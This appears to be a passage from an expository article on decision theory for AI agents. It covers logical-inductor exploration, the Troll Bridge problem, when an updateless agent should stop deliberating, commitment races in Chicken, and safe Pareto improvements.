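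Demski worked on this idea in *Predictable Exploration* and ran into two difficulties. If the agent can also foresee its exploration, it knows which act it is about to perform, and its estimates for the other acts become unreliable. The two-stage procedure avoids this by making exploration unpredictable only to the early beliefs. Roughly, the agent explores whenever the following statement is true:

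the early market prices this statement below 1 cent

If the price stayed below 1 cent, the statement would always be true and traders could profit by buying. If the price stayed above 1 cent, they could profit by selling. The price therefore stays close to 1 cent, and the early beliefs can't reveal when the agent will explore. A predictor that runs for longer than *f*(*n*) steps can find out by checking the price.

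The other difficulty arises in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating predictably gives the other player a reason to defect. Demski's solution is to explore policies instead of single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. In the earlier version of the game, each player either gives the other $3 or keeps $1. If NicerBot adds one percentage point to its estimate, an opponent who always defects gets $1.03 on average, and one who always cooperates gets $3. The opponent does best by cooperating 99% of the time, for an average of $3.01.

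NicerBot works less well against opponents that don't see that its cooperation depends on their own, because they will defect. It also works less well against shrewder opponents, which may defect deliberately until the agent tries an even more generous policy. Demski hoped only for partial progress on such games.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why logical inductors may find a good time to stop thinking in ASP even though proof-based agents can't. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor without proving it reliable, so there is probably a period when the agent is both predictable and well enough informed.

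### Troll Bridge

The two-stage procedure fails in the Troll Bridge problem. *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a troll that blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. Crossing merely to explore counts as a bad reason. In Demski's version, staying put is worth 5, crossing safely 10, and crossing as the bridge blows up 0.

The agent should cross whenever it isn't exploring. It can't learn this from exploration, because every exploratory crossing ends badly. An agent that started out optimistic could still cross when it wasn't exploring and find that the bridge held. But by Löb's theorem, even this agent eventually stops crossing. Let *C* be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

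1. Suppose that the agent can prove *C* during its first stage.
2. Its early beliefs then value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so it adopts a policy of staying.
3. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
4. So if *C* is provable in the first stage, *C* is true. The agent can work this out from its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, *C* is provable. The agent finds the proof and stops crossing.

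The argument applies once *n* is large enough for the early beliefs to take account of such proofs. A slower-growing *f* only postpones this. The first stage has to keep getting longer as *n* grows, or the early beliefs would stop improving. The agent therefore eventually finds the proof. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent using logical induction that may cross safely and collect the reward for a long time before it finds the proof and stops crossing.

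In a probabilistic version, the agent refuses to cross the bridge even though crossing safely would gain it 10 and an explosion would lose it only a millionth of a unit. Caution alone doesn't explain this. The agent is certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it never weighs the small loss against the large gain.

In a version without exploration, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. A reader defended the agent's refusal to cross. If it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was safe and therefore that its axioms were consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. A reply compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who assumes that only a madman would make a certain move, and so expects to play badly after making it. The player should work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is mad. The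 reply is persuasive because the agent's only evidence that crossing is a mistake is that it will refuse to cross.

Slepnev's diagonal step doesn't help, since the troll can count that step as another bad reason for crossing. But an agent that dropped both the diagonal step and exploration would again be vulnerable to the spurious proofs that arise in the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common than trolls.

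Demski had not checked every detail of the argument against the two-stage procedure. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in the comments and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and strongly favours crossing. Demski answered that this trader would lose its influence as soon as the theorem prover showed that crossing was bad. He accepted that the argument might fail for a logical inductor whose prices adjust to proofs more gradually.

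### When should the first stage end?

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". It works if the first stage ends after the agent's beliefs have become sensible but before the agent learns facts it is better off ignoring. The procedure doesn't specify when that is. With a shorter first stage, the agent can commit to paying in more logical muggings, but it also has to take wilder possibilities seriously when it chooses its policy.

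Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for muggings and ASP problems at the very start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the agent's earliest beliefs are too poor for it to recognise these problems. Richard Ngo suggested an even earlier stage of *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps, in which the agent would decide how to use its beliefs at *f*(*n*). If *f* is the base-2 logarithm and *n* is a million, the agent would make this decision after about four steps. Martín Soto answered that extra stages protect the agent better against harmful knowledge, but also make more depend on a very early stage, when the agent is likely to choose badly.

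Soto thinks this problem has no general solution. An agent that fixes its policy early chooses badly because it hasn't learned enough, but if it waits until it has learned too much, it loses the benefit of committing. To stop at the right point, it would need to know which facts to learn. It could know this only if it had already thought about them or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

The trillionth digit of pi illustrates the trade-off. An agent that doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even has good reason to adopt a policy of paying a mugger who uses it as a coin flip, but it loses that reason if it first works out that it is on the losing side. Yet knowing the digit could help in other situations, for example if someone offered a prize for it. An agent that could foresee every situation could decide in advance to use the digit for the prize and ignore it for the mugging, but real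 agents can't foresee them all.

The agent can't simply learn everything and decide afterwards what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. After finding out that the digit was against it, it would see no reason to ignore that fact. If it used a rule fixed beforehand, it would still have chosen its policy early, with whatever beliefs it had at the time.

Defenders of updateless theories answer that an agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. This is true, and an updateless agent can choose a policy of acting on what it learns. But its earlier self still had to decide which facts the policy should respond to, and may have known too little to decide well.

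An agent might learn from experience when to stop deliberating. It could use part of its time on smaller practice problems and notice that deciding early gets better results against slower predictors. But by the time it noticed this, it might already have thought about the real problem for too long.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial rule. The agent should use every fact that the predictor will hold fixed when it imagines the other outcome, and choose a policy only for the remaining facts. Suppose a mugger pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 if the bit were 0. The agent can first look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the hidden bit 75% of the time.

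| Policy | Average if the clue is 0 | Average if the clue is 1 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay if asked | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the clue is 1 | $0 | $1.25 | $0.625 |

Looking at the clue is worth 12.5 cents if the mugger keeps the clue the same when imagining a different hidden bit. If the mugger changes the clue to match that bit, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

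This rule is harder to apply to mathematical facts. The traders in a logical inductor may compute a digit of pi in many ways, including ways that hide what they are doing. A mugger who imagines a different digit might change the results of some of these calculations and miss others. Two agents that behave alike could then receive different amounts because they calculate differently, which would make the problem unfair.

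### Racing to commit first

A short first stage can also give an agent an advantage over other agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). The payoffs might be as follows, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| First driver dares | 9, 1 | −10, −10 |

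Each driver does best to dare if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will dare. Suppose both drivers choose their policies in two stages, and the first driver has the shorter first stage. The second driver can then work out the first driver's policy before choosing, as the predictor does in ASP. If that policy is to dare whatever happens, the second driver does best to swerve and gets 1, while the first gets 9. The second driver would have gained by committing even earlier, and the first would have too if their positions were reversed, so each has a reason to stop thinking sooner than the other.

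If both stop very early, neither can work out what the other has done. Suppose each driver expects to get 1 by waiting, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will take account of its commitment and swerve. Committing to dare is then worth:

9*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 19*p* − 10

This is more than 1 when *p* is above 11/19, or about 58%. If both drivers put *p* at 70%, each expects to get 3.3 by committing, so they both commit, crash, and get −10. More thought might have shown them that their estimates were too high, but each feared that thinking longer would let the other commit first.

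Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this danger for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. The agent that commits "first" is the one whose commitment the other takes into account, which may not be the one that commits earlier in time. Kokotajlo points out that even defensive commitments can clash. Two AI systems might each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of which demands are fair. Each could then see the other's demands as bullying, and their commitments would lock them into a war. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem. One objection is that advanced agents would foresee such disasters. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough.

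A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, is more optimistic. It argues that an agent which blindly commits to demanding everything has no bargaining power. Either the agent is too stupid to bargain with, or more intelligent beings made their own commitments before creating it, and others will bargain with those beings instead. This may deal with the crudest threats. But the two drivers above are not stupid and do not demand everything, and they crash because each misjudges the other. The post itself compares committing before reading the other side's commitments to a game of Chicken, though one with more options than driving straight or swerving.

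### Revising a commitment

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers agents that commit before they have thought of every possibility. Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and knows how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare in response to daring, and dares if she would swerve. A "crazy" predictor always dares. If *c* is the probability that the predictor is crazy, the payoffs in the table above give:

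- Daring whatever the predictor does: 9(1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 9 − 19*c*
- Swerving if the predictor dares: 1

Alice should therefore commit to daring if *c* is below 8/19, or about 42%. But suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring, expects the predictor to swerve, and then sees it dare. A closed-minded agent keeps its commitment and crashes, while an open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start and follows the policy that would have been best. If Alice is open-minded, she swerves if she decides on 50%, but still dares if she decides on 20%, because at that probability daring had an expected value of 5.2 from the start.

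A normal predictor can take advantage of this. If it knows that Alice will settle on 50%, it can dare so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Alice could protect herself by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let someone exploit her, but she would then crash into any predictor that really was crazy. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that was best from the start, judged by its revised beliefs. The paper favors accepting some exploitation. This helps an agent correct a bad commitment, but it doesn't remove the incentive to commit early.

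A cooling-off period would help in some cases. Each agent would announce its commitment, wait, and then confirm or withdraw it after seeing what the other had announced. This works only if neither agent can bind itself in any other way before the period ends.

### Making a crash less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, the drivers in Chicken could agree to replace the crash that happens when both dare with a milder outcome worth 0 to each. They would still choose between daring and swerving as if a crash were worth −10 to each. The two drivers who put *p* at 70% would get 0 instead of −10. If either driver would have swerved, nothing changes.

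The agreement works only if it doesn't make the drivers bolder. If they accounted for the milder outcome, committing to dare would be worth 9*p*, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 11%. They would then commit far more often than they did with the earlier threshold of 58%. A driver might also refuse to join if it suspected the other had raised its demands because the agreement existed.

The idea grew out of Oesterheld's unpublished work in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals, and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017. An agent with a surrogate goal comes to care about something that can be threatened without much real harm, in the hope that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally valued. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) found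 efficient methods for some versions of the problem of determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, and proved that other versions are computationally hard.

CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that CLR published a new research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April. Part of this work tests whether current AI models make commitments that would rule out such improvements later. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to develop the tests and what should count as a clear failure. Safe Pareto improvements could make a bad choice much less harmful, though they don't tell an agent how long to think before committing.

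### Is updatelessness the right aim?

Demski later became more doubtful about the whole approach. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he recalled two reasons for hoping that UDT would help several agents coordinate. A UDT agent might choose a policy that gave others an incentive to cooperate, or it might treat its own cooperation as evidence that other UDT agents would cooperate. He concluded that neither idea was enough, and that a solution would need new concepts that probably wouldn't look much like UDT. He suspected that this failure was connected to UDT's difficulties with logical uncertainty.

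An agent could instead ignore its observations but use the result of every calculation, as UDT already does. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays in counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin, but with a logical coin it refuses to pay once it has calculated that the coin went against it. Other agents may also gain an advantage over it by committing before it finishes calculating.

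Daniel Herrmann goes further and favours updating on everything, without using counterfactuals. An agent that does this can always use its latest beliefs and never has to decide when to stop learning. But in ASP, it computes the forecast, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.
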